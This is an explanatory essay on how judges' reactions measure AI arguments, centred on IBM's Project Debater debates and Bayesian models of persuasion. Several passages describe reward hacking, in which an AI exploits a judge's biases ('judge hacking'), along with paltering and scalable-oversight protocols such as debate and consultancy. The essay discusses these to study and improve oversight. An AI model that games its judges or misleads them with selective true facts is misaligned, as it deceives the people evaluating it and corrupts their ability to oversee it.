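# When judges find an AI informative but unpersuasive, and what that divergence reveals

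## What can a judge tell us about an AI's argument?

In February 2019, Project Debater, a computer system that IBM built to debate people, argued for preschool subsidies against the champion debater Harish Natarajan before an audience in San Francisco. Fortune (2019) reported that the audience voted Natarajan the winner but said the machine had better enriched their knowledge.

In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Noam Slonim, who co-led the project, explained that his team asked audiences for their position on the motion before and after the debate, and also which side had taught them more. The two answers do not contradict each other, because a listener can learn many new facts about preschools, for example, without changing her opinion.

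A judge is the person or model that hears an AI's argument and reacts to it with a rating, a belief or a verdict. Researchers collect these reactions to find out how well an AI argues, and they can also use them to train one. Any recorded reaction that someone could use for either purpose is a judge signal. The signals look much alike on a questionnaire, so they are easy to confuse.

### Ratings of learning and of quality

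Perceived informativeness is how much a judge says they learned, or how much new information they say they received. IBM asked people which of two speakers had taught them more. Their answers don't show how much they felt they had learned, since someone who learned almost nothing from either speaker can still pick one. A rating scale can show the amount. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot and then rate, from 1 to 10, how much new information it had given them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate, from 0 to 100, how much they felt they had learned from the conversation.

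A judge can answer those two wordings differently. Someone who hears a startling statistic and disbelieves it would say that she received new information but learned nothing. Someone who finally understands a familiar fact may say that she learned something but received no new information. Neither wording shows whether the information was correct, and an invented statistic is at least as new to the listener as a real one.

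An argument quality rating scores how strong, clear, relevant or convincing an argument seems, but doesn't measure whether it changed anyone's beliefs. Costello's team asked for a rating from 1, "extremely weak", to 5, "extremely strong". *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how IBM's researchers evaluated Project Debater's speeches. They told crowd workers to imagine themselves in a debate audience and to say how far they agreed that a speech was "a good opening speech for supporting the topic". Fifteen people read each speech without knowing who or what had produced it. Other researchers show arguments in pairs instead of using a scale. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) describes a dataset by Habernal and Gurevych in which annotators picked the more convincing argument in each pair and gave their reasons.

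A debate coach can give full marks to a speech for a policy she would vote against, so her rating of its quality may not reflect her opinion of the policy. A "convincing" rating is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the argument convinced the rater or that the rater expects it to convince other people. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) warns that a message can score well on such measures and still fail to change attitudes or behavior. It also collects cases in which people rated a message lower when it was labeled as written by an AI, which means that the scores depend partly on who raters think wrote the message.

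### Measuring a change of mind

To find out whether an argument moved anyone, researchers ask for the belief itself, twice. Belief change is the difference between a judge's stated belief before and after hearing the argument. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues each person set a slider between 0 (definitely false) and 100 (definitely true), talked to the chatbot, and set the slider again. The chatbot had an assigned side, a position it had to defend whether or not it was true. To put both sides on one scale, the researchers counted movement toward the assigned side as positive:

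aligned change = s × (belief after − belief before)

Here s is +1 when the AI argues for the claim and −1 when it argues against it. A person who drops from 55 to 40 after talking to an AI that argues against the claim has an aligned change of +15.

People's answers also drift when they are asked the same question twice. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with policy positions as the average of three 0–100 items, and accounted for this drift by comparing their results with those of a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Costello and colleagues left out such a group because earlier work with the same method had found that its members' answers barely changed.

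A positive number means that the AI moved people toward its position, whether or not that position was right, and many policy questions have no known right answer to check it against. Because the scale stops at 100, a person who starts at 90 can rise by only ten points, however good the argument. An average change of ten points may mean that everyone shifted a little, or that one person in ten moved from one end of the scale to the other. A change near zero doesn't prove that the judge ignored what she heard, since new facts may point in opposite directions or support what she already thought.

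### Verdicts and the vote-gain rule

A verdict is the judge's final choice of an answer or a winner. It is the simplest signal to collect and the coarsest. A judge who is 51% sure of an answer and one who is 99% sure of it return the same verdict, so experimenters often also ask for a confidence score. A verdict also depends on what the judge believed beforehand, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the argument.

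Oxford-style debates, the format of the American series Intelligence Squared (now Open to Debate), account for prior opinion by polling the audience before and after the debate. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) explains that audience members vote for the motion, against it, or undecided each time, and the side whose share of the vote rises by more percentage points wins. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the side in favor won by gaining 20 percentage points to the other side's 5. Both sides can gain because both can win over undecided voters.

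The audience votes on the motion, not on who debated better, and the organizers work out the winner from the change in the vote. The result is therefore closer to a measure of how much the whole crowd's beliefs changed than to a judgment of skill. A debater can also win while most of the audience still disagrees, as Natarajan did in 2019, according to figures in Business Insider South Africa.

One known defect of the rule is that it records only net movement. Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* gives the example of a debate in which the vote against the motion rose from 45% to 61%, and concludes that 16% of the audience changed their minds. The true figure could be much higher, since people who switched in opposite directions cancel out.

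The audience's starting positions also affect who wins. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 Intelligence Squared debates, reports how many people each side converted. In a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, 57% of the audience began in favor of the motion and 25% against. The side in favor converted 44% of its opponents and 39% of the undecided, while the side against converted 26% of its opponents and 33% of the undecided. The side against still won under the official rule, because 26% of the larger camp was more people than 44% of the smaller one. The analysis found six debates in which the official rule and a comparison of conversion rates picked opposite winners. If nobody holds a speaker's position at the start, that speaker's share of the audience cannot fall. The economist Bryan Caplan, who had just won a debate under the rule, complained on Econlib (2020) that such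 a speaker cannot lose, which is slightly too strong because the other side could still gain more from the undecided.

### Quizzes and answer keys

The measures so far depend on what judges say about themselves or which side they choose. A quiz tests what they know. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) gave people the same questions about a political issue before and after a conversation with a chatbot, and measured knowledge gain as the difference in score. They tracked changes in confidence separately. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a variant that mixes true and false statements. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7 (the scale is shown in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*), and learning is measured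 as rising belief in the true statements and falling belief in the false ones.

Researchers measure learning directly because people misjudge how much they have learned. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) report high perceived understanding alongside the lowest measured learning. In *KnowSim* (2026), people who rated a chatbot's quality higher tended to learn less. *Search or Chat?* (2026) measures perceived learning and learning gain separately for debated topics, and notes that most comparisons of chatbots with search engines had relied on self-reports.

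A quiz covers only the questions on it, though, and a judge who knew all the answers at the start can't improve their score. The quiz also doesn't show whether the judge used what they learned to reach a verdict.

Accuracy against a known answer is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the experimenter's answer key. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few laypeople follow, such as mirror life. Their judges chose a statement and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, then read the arguments and did both again. The first round is essential because a guesser scores about 50% with two options, and a judge who already knew the answer scores higher without any help from the AI.

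An answer key also lets us grade the other signals. Truth-tracking is how much higher a judge signal is when the argued position is true than when it is false. One simple way to calculate it is to subtract the average signal for false positions from the average for true ones. If listeners give an AI 7 out of 10 for new information in both cases, the difference is zero, so the rating does not track truth. The measure depends on whether the position is true, not whether each sentence defending it is. A speaker can mislead people using only true statements, which is called paltering.

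### Which signal becomes the reward

The choice of signal shapes an AI system during training, because developers adjust a model toward whatever earns a high score. If the score is a judge's reaction, the model gets better at producing that reaction. It may do so by reward hacking, which means earning a high training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Carro and colleagues call it "judge hacking" when an AI exploits the judge's biases.

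The danger grows as the AI comes to know more than the people checking it. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways a weaker supervisor can judge the work of a more capable AI. At least on the most important questions, these methods have to rely on the judge's reactions instead of an answer key, because a supervisor who had the key would not need the help.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training chatbots. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is then trained to give answers with a high predicted score. RLHF therefore normally rewards what raters prefer, which is closest to a rating of argument quality. Raters who check the facts will take accuracy into account, but those who are tired or don't know the subject well enough will reward answers that look good.

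In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue opposite answers to a question before a judge, and the AI whose answer the judge picks gets the reward. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's errors, so that the judge can correctly decide a question she could not have settled alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) presents debate as a way to label rewards when the judge is weaker than the debaters.

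In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it before deciding. Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate. In their version, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A developer who trained on consultancy would normally base the reward on the verdict too, so that the AI is rewarded whenever the judge accepts its answer. Carro and colleagues treat the setup as a simulation of the RLHF signal, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that it has the same structure as everyday use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. The term is not always used the same way, however. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares debate with a consultancy in which nobody forces the AI to argue for a falsehood,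 which is a harder baseline for debate to beat.

Every combination of these outcomes occurs in everyday conversation. In the table below, an argument is informative if the listener would say they learned something and persuasive if it changed their mind. "True" and "false" describe the position the speaker argued for.

| Informative? | Persuasive? | Position | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
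| Yes | Yes | True | A mechanic measures the worn brake pads in front of a driver who had planned to wait, and the driver agrees to replace them. |
| Yes | Yes | False | A seller describes a used car's new tires and full service record, all accurately, and a wary buyer comes to believe that the failing engine is sound. |
| Yes | No | True | A museum guide explains how the Greeks measured the round Earth to a visitor who never doubted that it was round. |
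| Yes | No | False | A friend who thinks the Moon landings were faked teaches you a lot about 1960s cameras, and you still think they happened. |
| No | Yes | True | A neighbor says "trust me, the bridge is closed," and the driver turns around. |
| No | Yes | False | A colleague insists for the third time that the meeting is on Thursday, and you give in. It is on Wednesday. |
| No | No | True | A smoker who doubts the risks hears the usual warning again and shrugs. |
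| No | No | False | An email announces a lottery prize, and the recipient deletes it. |

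## Why did audiences call Project Debater informative and vote for its human opponent?

IBM designed Project Debater to find useful sentences in other people's writing and join them into a speech. Slonim and colleagues describe how, before any debate, the system split about 400 million newspaper articles into sentences and indexed them by the words, people and concepts they mention. Once it received a motion, it had 15 minutes to search that index. Neural networks ranked the sentences by how likely each was to be a relevant argument, and other software sorted them into those for and against the motion.

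A sentence can be on topic without supporting either side of a debate. *Project Debater*, Slonim's set of slides about the system, gives two statistics that turned up for the motion that blood donation should be mandatory. Donors are 88% less likely to have a heart attack, which is a reason to donate, and students make up about 80% of donors, which supports neither side. The system had to keep the first and discard the second. It also had to identify which side a sentence supported, since using one from the wrong side would help the opponent. When it looked for alternatives to a policy, it once proposed global cooling as a welcome alternative to global warming.

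The second source of material was a store of general arguments that people had written or edited by hand. A New Yorker article, excerpted in *Articles repérés par Hervé Le Crosnier*, traces the idea to a debate champion who advised the team in 2016. He told them that he saw a debate about banning prostitution and one about banning alcohol as the same debate. An opponent of either ban can warn of a black market, for example. The store also held quotations, analogies and ways to frame an opening.

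Project Debater prepared its rebuttals in advance by listing claims the opponent might make and matching replies to them. It then converted the opponent's speech to text, checked which claims had come up, and used the matching replies. It could also respond to a single charged word, such as "harmful", with a reply IBM's team had written. A final program removed repetition, grouped the arguments by theme and fitted them into a template.

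The resulting speeches relied heavily on retrieved material. Across 78 test motions, Slonim and colleagues found that sentences from the articles supplied about 42% of the words, the general arguments 27%, stock phrases 18%, and replies to the opponent only 11%. The share for replies is low partly because the count includes opening speeches, which have nothing to rebut yet.

### The 2018 debates

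IBM first showed Project Debater to an outside audience in June 2018 in San Francisco. The system argued for subsidizing space exploration against Noa Ovadia, Israel's 2016 national debate champion, and then for greater use of telemedicine against another Israeli debater, Dan Zafrir. The Irish Times' *Man 1, machine 1* reports that in both debates the audience voted that the machine had worse delivery but gave more information. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli debate champs beat computer, just barely* adds that Zafrir's lead on delivery was slim.

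In one of the two debates, Ovadia moved a net two people out of a few dozen toward her side, according to Open to Debate's *An IBM computer debates humans, and wins, in a new, nuanced competition*. In the other, on telemedicine, Project Debater gained nine. ArtsJournal's *AI Debates Humans… And Wins* reports that these nine had been undecided and that Zafrir changed nobody's mind.

Chris Reed, a University of Dundee computer scientist who attended the debate, wrote in The Conversation's *IBM's debating computer* that the audience was about 50 journalists. If all of them voted, a gain of nine people would be 18 percentage points, about as large as Natarajan's winning gain in the 2019 debate. However, according to The Irish Times, many IBM employees were also in the room and may have been rooting for their machine.

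### The preschool debate

About 700 people were in the theater for the February 2019 debate, and 416 of them voted both before and after it, according to Government Technology's *Human bests IBM's Project Debater AI in public showdown*. Project Debater argued that preschool improves children's later health and income, that it reduces crime, and that society owes it to the poor. Natarajan called preschool subsidies a "politically motivated giveaway to the middle class" and argued that other programs would do more about poverty.

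Felix Online's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019) gives the fullest set of results. Slonim and colleagues confirm the starting shares for and against, and The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019) reports the same closing shares.

| Position on preschool subsidies | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| For (Project Debater's side) | 79% | 62% | −17 |
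| Against (Natarajan's side) | 13% | 30% | +17 |
| Undecided | 8% | 8% (the remainder) | 0 |

In answer to a separate question, 58% of the audience said Project Debater had better enriched their knowledge, and 20% said Natarajan had. The other 22% presumably rated the two equally or didn't answer. VentureBeat reported "more than 50 percent" for the machine and Synced reported "almost 60 percent", both consistent with 58%. Government Technology, which reprinted a Mercury News story, says Natarajan better enriched the audience's knowledge, but this is almost certainly a mistake, since the other accounts all give this result to the machine.

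VentureBeat also differs from the rest by calling the contest to change minds a draw. It reports that 17% of the audience against the motion and 17% of the audience in favor changed their minds, which can't be right. If these are shares of the whole audience, more people left the opposition than the 13% who started in it. If they are shares of each camp, support would have lost at most 13 points and ended no lower than about 66%, instead of 62%. The reporter probably mistook the net changes, a 17-point fall in support and a 17-point rise in opposition, for the shares of people who switched.

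### Could it have been a draw anyway?

Even so, the vote is compatible with a draw. Suppose that the undecided stayed where they were, that Natarajan converted a share *s* of the people who began in favor, and that Project Debater converted a share *o* of those who began against. Then:

support after = 79 − 79*s* + 13*o*

opposition after = 13 + 79*s* − 13*o*

If each speaker converted 26% of the people who disagreed with them, Natarajan would take about 20.5 points from the AI's side and lose about 3.4 points from his own. Support would fall to 61.8% and opposition would rise to 30.2%, which round to the published results. Natarajan would win by a wide margin even though both speakers converted the same share.

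Many other pairs of numbers give the same totals. All that the totals require is that 79*s* − 13*o* = 17.

| Share of opponents the AI converted | Share of supporters Natarajan converted | People who switched, out of 416 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | about 71 |
| 26% | 26% | about 99 |
| 50% | 30% | about 125 |
| 100% | 38% | about 179 |

Natarajan was clearly the more persuasive speaker in the first row, and the machine was in the last two. The vote therefore narrows his conversion rate to between 22% and 38% but doesn't limit the machine's at all. If some undecided people also changed position, even his rate is less certain.

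Identifying the right row requires knowing how each person voted both times, which the totals don't show. *Winning a Debate* notes that Intelligence Squared has measured these individual switches at its own debates since 2012, so the organizers know how to collect them.

Even with that data, equal conversion rates wouldn't prove equal skill. The few people in the hall who opposed preschool subsidies may have held their view more firmly than the many who favored them, which would have made a quarter of the opponents harder to convert. People also change their answers between polls for no particular reason, and if a quarter of each camp had done so, the totals would look the same.

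### How readers rated the speeches

Slonim and colleagues acknowledge that audience votes are a poor way to measure the system, and most of their evaluation uses written speeches instead. Their blind test compared up to nine opening speeches for each of the 78 motions. Some came from other software, some consisted of arguments that people had written or checked, and two were transcripts of expert debaters.

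*Up for Debate* reports that Project Debater averaged 4.1 out of 5 and a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on debate speeches averaged 3.2. Project Debater also scored significantly higher than the speeches made of human-written or human-checked arguments. The expert debaters scored slightly but significantly higher than Project Debater.

A second test came closer to a debate. Twenty people per motion read an opening speech by Project Debater, an opposing speech by a human expert, and a second speech by Project Debater that was supposed to include a rebuttal. They rated whether the first speaker was giving "a decent performance in this debate". The average rating was above the neutral 3 for 75 of the 78 motions and at least 4 for 50.

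This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The human expert had been answering another person's opening speech, so the two sides were not always responding to each other. Readers didn't rate the human, and the controls used for comparison were deliberately poor, such as a debate whose last speech was about a different motion. The test shows that people found the machine's performance acceptable, but not whether a human would have done better in the same debate or whether any reader changed their mind.

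The team also compared good and bad speeches on another 36 motions. The machine's three speeches totaled 1,496 words on average in the best-rated group and 793 in the worst-rated group. Most of the difference was in material from the newspaper articles. The worst-rated group also contained all of the speeches with pervasive errors, so the raters may have marked speeches down for those errors as well as for the lack of content.

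### Why the two answers diverged in 2019

The starting vote alone put the machine at a severe disadvantage. Slonim and colleagues point out that it had only 21% of the audience left to convince, while Natarajan had 87%. Supporters outnumbered opponents about six to one, so to break even on people who switched sides, the machine had to convert opponents at about six times the rate at which Natarajan converted supporters. Once he had converted more than about 16% of the supporters, the machine could not break even on those switches even by converting every opponent.

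Other debates show a similar pattern. In the data behind *Winning a Debate*, the side in favor began with at least 60% of the vote in seven debates and lost six of them. That is a small sample, though, and the side against did not have the same trouble when it started far ahead.

The starting vote also explains much of the gap between the two answers. Everyone in the theater could name Project Debater as the better source of knowledge, but at most 21% could show by changing their vote that it had persuaded them.

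Project Debater filled its speeches with studies and quotations, which gave it an obvious advantage when audiences were asked who taught them more. Slonim, who led the project, told Scientific American that it scored significantly higher than humans on that question "in almost all the debates that we had". He gave no counts, but if he is right, the result doesn't depend on the topic of preschools or on Natarajan, and it is less likely that audiences were crediting the speaker they agreed with.

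But those studies didn't answer Natarajan's main point, which probably best explains why he gained votes. He could accept that preschool helps children and still argue that the money would help poor families more if the government spent it on something else. To rebut this, the machine would have had to compare preschool with the alternatives.

Project Debater had met the same argument in 2018, when Ovadia said there were more pressing needs than space travel. According to the BBC's *IBM’s machine argues, pretty convincingly, with humans*, it agreed that other things might matter more, called that "beside the point", and repeated that space exploration benefits society. It lost both debates about subsidies and won the one about telemedicine, which was not about government spending. Three debates with different opponents can't establish a pattern, but Slonim and colleagues found a related weakness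 in their written tests. For the motion "we should not subsidize athletes", the system produced several arguments about athletes' health problems and only partly addressed whether subsidies were a good idea.

Reed had a similar complaint after the 2018 debates, writing that the machine "pays no heed to its audience, nor its opponent", and that its rebuttal increasingly sounded like repetition. It also cited people who didn't seem particularly relevant, such as the German official and Arab sheikh mentioned in KQED's *IBM computer proves formidable against 2 human debaters*. In 2019 it quoted the former Australian prime minister Gough Whitlam to an audience in San Francisco and dated his words to 1973, although iTnews' *IBM's Project Debater loses live debate to human champion* traces them to a 1972 speech. Few people in the theater could have noticed the discrepancy, and a listener who hadn't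 heard of Whitlam would still have learned something new.

Many reporters blamed the voice. TechTarget called it "far too monotone", and *IBM's AI 'Miss Debater' Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion* (Carville and Kahn, 2019) named the ability to speak with emotion as the biggest human advantage. The machine did make emotional appeals. In MPR News' *AI vs human preschool debate* (2019), it asks whether its opponents would "prefer poor people on their doorsteps". But a flat voice may have weakened such lines more than it weakened statistics, which would hurt the vote more than the knowledge rating. Slonim also said that the team had focused on logic over emotion and that this might explain some of the results.

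The voice can't be the whole explanation, because the machine won votes on telemedicine despite its synthetic voice and a worse rating for delivery. Human experts also kept their lead when people read the speeches instead of hearing them. That lead was small among readers, so delivery may well have widened it on stage. Having a human actor read the machine's speeches aloud would settle this, but nobody ran that experiment.

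The knowledge rating may also partly reflect low expectations. Verdict reports that the machine performed far better than many in the audience had expected. People who expect nonsense from a computer and hear a coherent speech with sources may give it extra credit. Slonim suggested another explanation, that audiences trust figures more when a machine quotes them. Either effect would raise the machine's rating without anyone learning more from it.

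The audience was unusual as well. Carville and Kahn describe hundreds of journalists, tech industry insiders and software engineers at an IBM conference, and TechSpot's *Human champion beats IBM's AI in debating challenge* adds that some of the area's top school debaters attended. These people may value data more than most, or want the technology to succeed. Either preference would help explain the 58%, but sympathy for the machine should have won it votes too, and it lost them. With such an unusual audience, the percentages may not hold for the general public. The audience was also reacting to a 2019 system that assembled speeches from existing text. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that newer language models are more persuasive than expert humans in written conversations.

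To find out how much of the 58% came from the speeches themselves, researchers would have to ask the knowledge question of people who don't know which speaker is the machine. IBM's crowd workers read speeches without knowing this, but the published ratings measure how good the speeches were rather than how much readers learned, and the human experts scored slightly higher.

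## Can a careful judge learn a lot and keep the same verdict?

Suppose a woman left the 2019 debate saying that Project Debater had taught her more than Natarajan had, but voted as she had before the debate. She may have been stubborn, or she may have weighed what she heard correctly. Probability theory gives a rule for how far a judge should change her mind, and a judge who follows it can learn a lot without changing her verdict.

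### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayesian updating means revising a belief in proportion to the strength of the evidence. The arithmetic is easiest with odds. Someone who is 80% sure of a claim puts the odds at 4 to 1 in its favor. When she hears new evidence, she multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

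odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a city councillor is 80% sure that a bus lane would shorten journeys. One AI tells her about a trial on a similar street. She thinks its result was six times as likely if bus lanes work as if they don't, so her odds rise from 4 to 24 and her belief rises to 96%. A second AI then shows her a traffic count from her own city that is six times as likely if the lane would fail as if it would work. Its likelihood ratio is 1/6, so her odds return to 4 and her belief to 80%. She could rate both AIs highly for new information even though her opinion of the bus lane hasn't changed overall.

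Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If five articles describe the same trial, she should count that trial once.

Information gain is a measure of how much a belief has changed. The usual formula is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old one. For a yes-or-no question, with *p* as the old belief and *q* as the new one, both written as fractions:

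information gain = *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The result is in bits, and a judge who goes from 50% to certainty gains one bit. The councillor gained 0.16 bits from the trial and 0.25 bits from the traffic count, but her gain from start to finish is zero because she ended with the same belief she started with. The formula counts only her belief about the bus lane, so it leaves out whatever she learned about the other street, which a quiz might detect.

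Two judges each side with whichever answer they think more likely. One starts out 90% confident in her answer and hears a piece of evidence as strong as the traffic count, with a likelihood ratio of 1/6. Her confidence falls to 60%, so her verdict stands. The other starts at 52%, hears evidence that barely favors the opposite answer, and drops to 48%, which reverses his verdict. She gained almost a hundred times as much information as he did.

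| What the judge hears | Belief before | Belief after | Information gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong evidence on both sides | 80% | 80% | 0 bits | Unchanged |
| Strong evidence against | 90% | 60% | 0.45 bits | Unchanged |
| Weak evidence against | 52% | 48% | 0.005 bits | Reversed |

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, measure news by its value to someone making a decision. If she has only two options, news has value only when it moves her belief past the cutoff at which she would switch, and it has more value the further past the cutoff it moves her belief. By that measure, the fall from 90% to 60% has no value and the fall from 52% to 48% has a little.

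Frankel and Kamenica show that the value of news is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for some decisions and the squared distance between the old and new beliefs for others. The squared distance also underlies a common scoring rule for forecasts. The plain distance is not the value of news for any decision, which is awkward for persuasion experiments because they usually report it, as points on a slider. A move from 50% to 60% and a move from 89% to 99% are both ten points, but the second is about four times as large by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

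### Why a rational judge can't expect to be persuaded

If the councillor knew that tomorrow's speech would leave her 90% sure, she should be 90% sure today. More generally, a rational judge's expected later belief equals her present one. She may expect to change her mind, but not in a particular direction.

The proof takes two steps. Multiplying the chance that she hears a particular speech by the belief she would hold afterward gives the chance that she hears that speech and the claim is true. Adding these products over every possible speech gives the chance that the claim is true, which is her present belief.

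Economists who study persuasion rely on this result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that it is the only limit rationality places on how a speaker can change a judge's beliefs, and that it still leaves the speaker many ways to influence them. In the paper's example, a prosecutor who wants convictions faces a judge who wants to reach the right verdict and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but he has to report the outcome honestly.

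Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. When it implicates someone, the judge's belief in guilt rises from 30% to 50%. At 50% she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts, though the prosecutor could break the tie by implicating slightly fewer innocent people. When the investigation clears someone, her belief falls to zero. Her average belief is still 30%, as it has to be (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%), but she convicts 60 people, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

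Her verdicts are no more accurate than if she had heard nothing. Without an investigation, she would acquit everyone and be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With it, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones it clears, again a total of 70. She gains an average of 0.28 bits per case and changes her verdict in most cases, but only the prosecutor benefits. A speaker can therefore win verdicts from a rational judge even though he can't shift her average belief, and he can give her real information without making her verdicts more accurate.

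The prosecutor reports his results honestly, while real advocates hide evidence that hurts them. But a judge who knows that a speaker may be hiding something can take the speaker's silence into account. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a speaker who chooses which experiments to run and which results to show. This speaker can still do as well as the prosecutor if he can always run at least one experiment and the judge has some response available that the speaker would like no better than any outcome of the honest version.

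### Separating persuasion from truth

The expected-belief result leads to a test of how people respond to an AI. Suppose a researcher flips a coin to decide which side of a claim the AI will defend, and tells the judge so. The assigned side is then unrelated to whether the claim is true, so learning it should not change the judge's belief. Whatever the AI says next is evidence, so the expected change in her belief is zero whichever side the AI defends. Averaged over many judges and claims, the aligned change, or movement toward the assigned side, should therefore be zero.

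A careful judge can pass this test and still pay close attention to the AI. Suppose the AI gives a strong speech 90% of the time when its side is true and 60% of the time when its side is false, and otherwise gives a weak one. The judge knows these rates and starts at 50%. A strong speech has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises her belief in the AI's side by 10 points to 60%. A weak speech has a ratio of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, which lowers her belief by 30 points to 20%. The coin makes the AI's side true half the time, so three speeches in four are strong, and her average change in belief is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0 points.

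If researchers know which claims are true, they can learn more by averaging separately. Let *T* be the average move toward the assigned side when that side is true, and *F* the average move toward it when it is false. Then:

persuasion part = (*T* + *F*)/2

truth part = (*T* − *F*)/2

The persuasion part is how far the AI moves people toward its side, whether or not it is right. It equals the average movement toward the AI's side when half of the assigned sides are true, and it should be zero for a careful judge. The truth part is how far people move toward the truth on average, which is half the truth-tracking difference for belief change. Costello and colleagues' conversations about conspiracy theories are one source of data for this calculation.

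The table applies it to three judges who hear the same mix of strong and weak speeches. The credulous judge adds 20 points for a strong speech and overlooks weak ones. The suspicious judge gives no credit for a strong speech and takes off 20 points for a weak one.

| Judge | *T* | *F* | Persuasion part | Truth part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | +6 | −6 | 0 | 6 |
| Credulous | +18 | +12 | 15 | 3 |
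| Suspicious | −2 | −8 | −5 | 3 |

The credulous judge moved further toward the AI's position than the other judges did, by 15 points on average, but she moved only half as far toward the truth as the careful judge. Belief change alone therefore doesn't show which judge the AI helped most. The suspicious judge did no better than the credulous one, so distrusting everything an AI says isn't a good defense against it.

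### When the test misleads

Judges who reason well can still show a persuasion part above zero if they don't know that a coin chose the chatbot's side. Many people would assume that a chatbot argues for what its training data supports. If they think it picks the true side 80% of the time, they should go from 50% to 80% as soon as they hear which side it is on. Since the coin chose the side, they would move 30 points toward true and false positions alike. The persuasion part would be 30 because the researcher withheld a fact that the judges needed.

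They may also misjudge how well the AI can defend a falsehood. Suppose the judge in the example thought that false positions get a strong speech only 20% of the time, perhaps because she is used to weaker models. If the real figure is 60%, she would treat a strong speech as much better evidence than it is and move from 50% to 82%. Her persuasion part would be about 14 points, even though her arithmetic is correct.

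Another assumption is that the judge's starting beliefs match the real odds. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) makes the same assumption in its tests, which build on the expected-belief result. The assumption clearly fails for someone who is 80% sure of a false conspiracy theory, since almost any honest evidence should lower her belief. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies persuasion between rational people who start from different beliefs. A speaker who knows that the judge is wrong can reasonably expect to shift her belief.

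The coin removes most of this problem, because a fall in belief counts as movement toward the AI when the AI argues against the theory and as movement away when the AI argues for it. With the speeches from the earlier example, the 80% believer would move about 5 points toward an AI that argued against her theory and about 9 points away from one that argued for it. These average to about −2, so the persuasion part is close to zero but not exactly zero. Random changes between two slider settings also cancel on average, unless people start so near the end of the scale that they can only move one way.

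A persuasion part of zero can also mislead, because it can come from a judge who ignores the AI completely or from one whose mistakes offset each other. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports, from a laboratory experiment and from betting and financial market data, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If they treat arguments the same way, an AI could move them too far with a long list of weak points, while an opponent's one decisive objection would move them too little. These errors could cancel in an average, making the judges look perfectly rational.

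Other tests can catch some of these mistakes without an answer key. Augenblick and Rabin compare how much a person's belief moves, measured as the sum of squared changes, with how much uncertainty the person loses. Someone who swings from 30% to 70% and back several times has moved a lot but is no more certain than before. For a rational person, the two quantities are equal on average. Among more than three thousand forecasters who predicted geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, movement was 20% higher than it should have been. No one was trying to persuade these forecasters, so some excess movement is probably normal and shouldn't be blamed on an AI.

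Language models that serve as judges tend to have the opposite problem, moving further toward the view they started with. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) had six models reason step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. It then tested whether a model's starting belief predicted which way it would move. For a rational judge it would not, and the score would be zero. A score of 0.1 means that, with each step of reasoning, a model starting at 90% moves 8 percentage points further upward than one starting at 10%.

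The models drifted toward their starting view in 51 of 54 setups, with an average score of 0.10 for opinions and 0.04 for forecasts. In forecasting, higher scores went with less accurate predictions. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, although these estimates were noisier. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But a judge that mostly reinforces its own first impression could easily have a persuasion part near zero, so researchers who use models as judges need to check for both faults.

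### Accepting the facts and keeping the opinion

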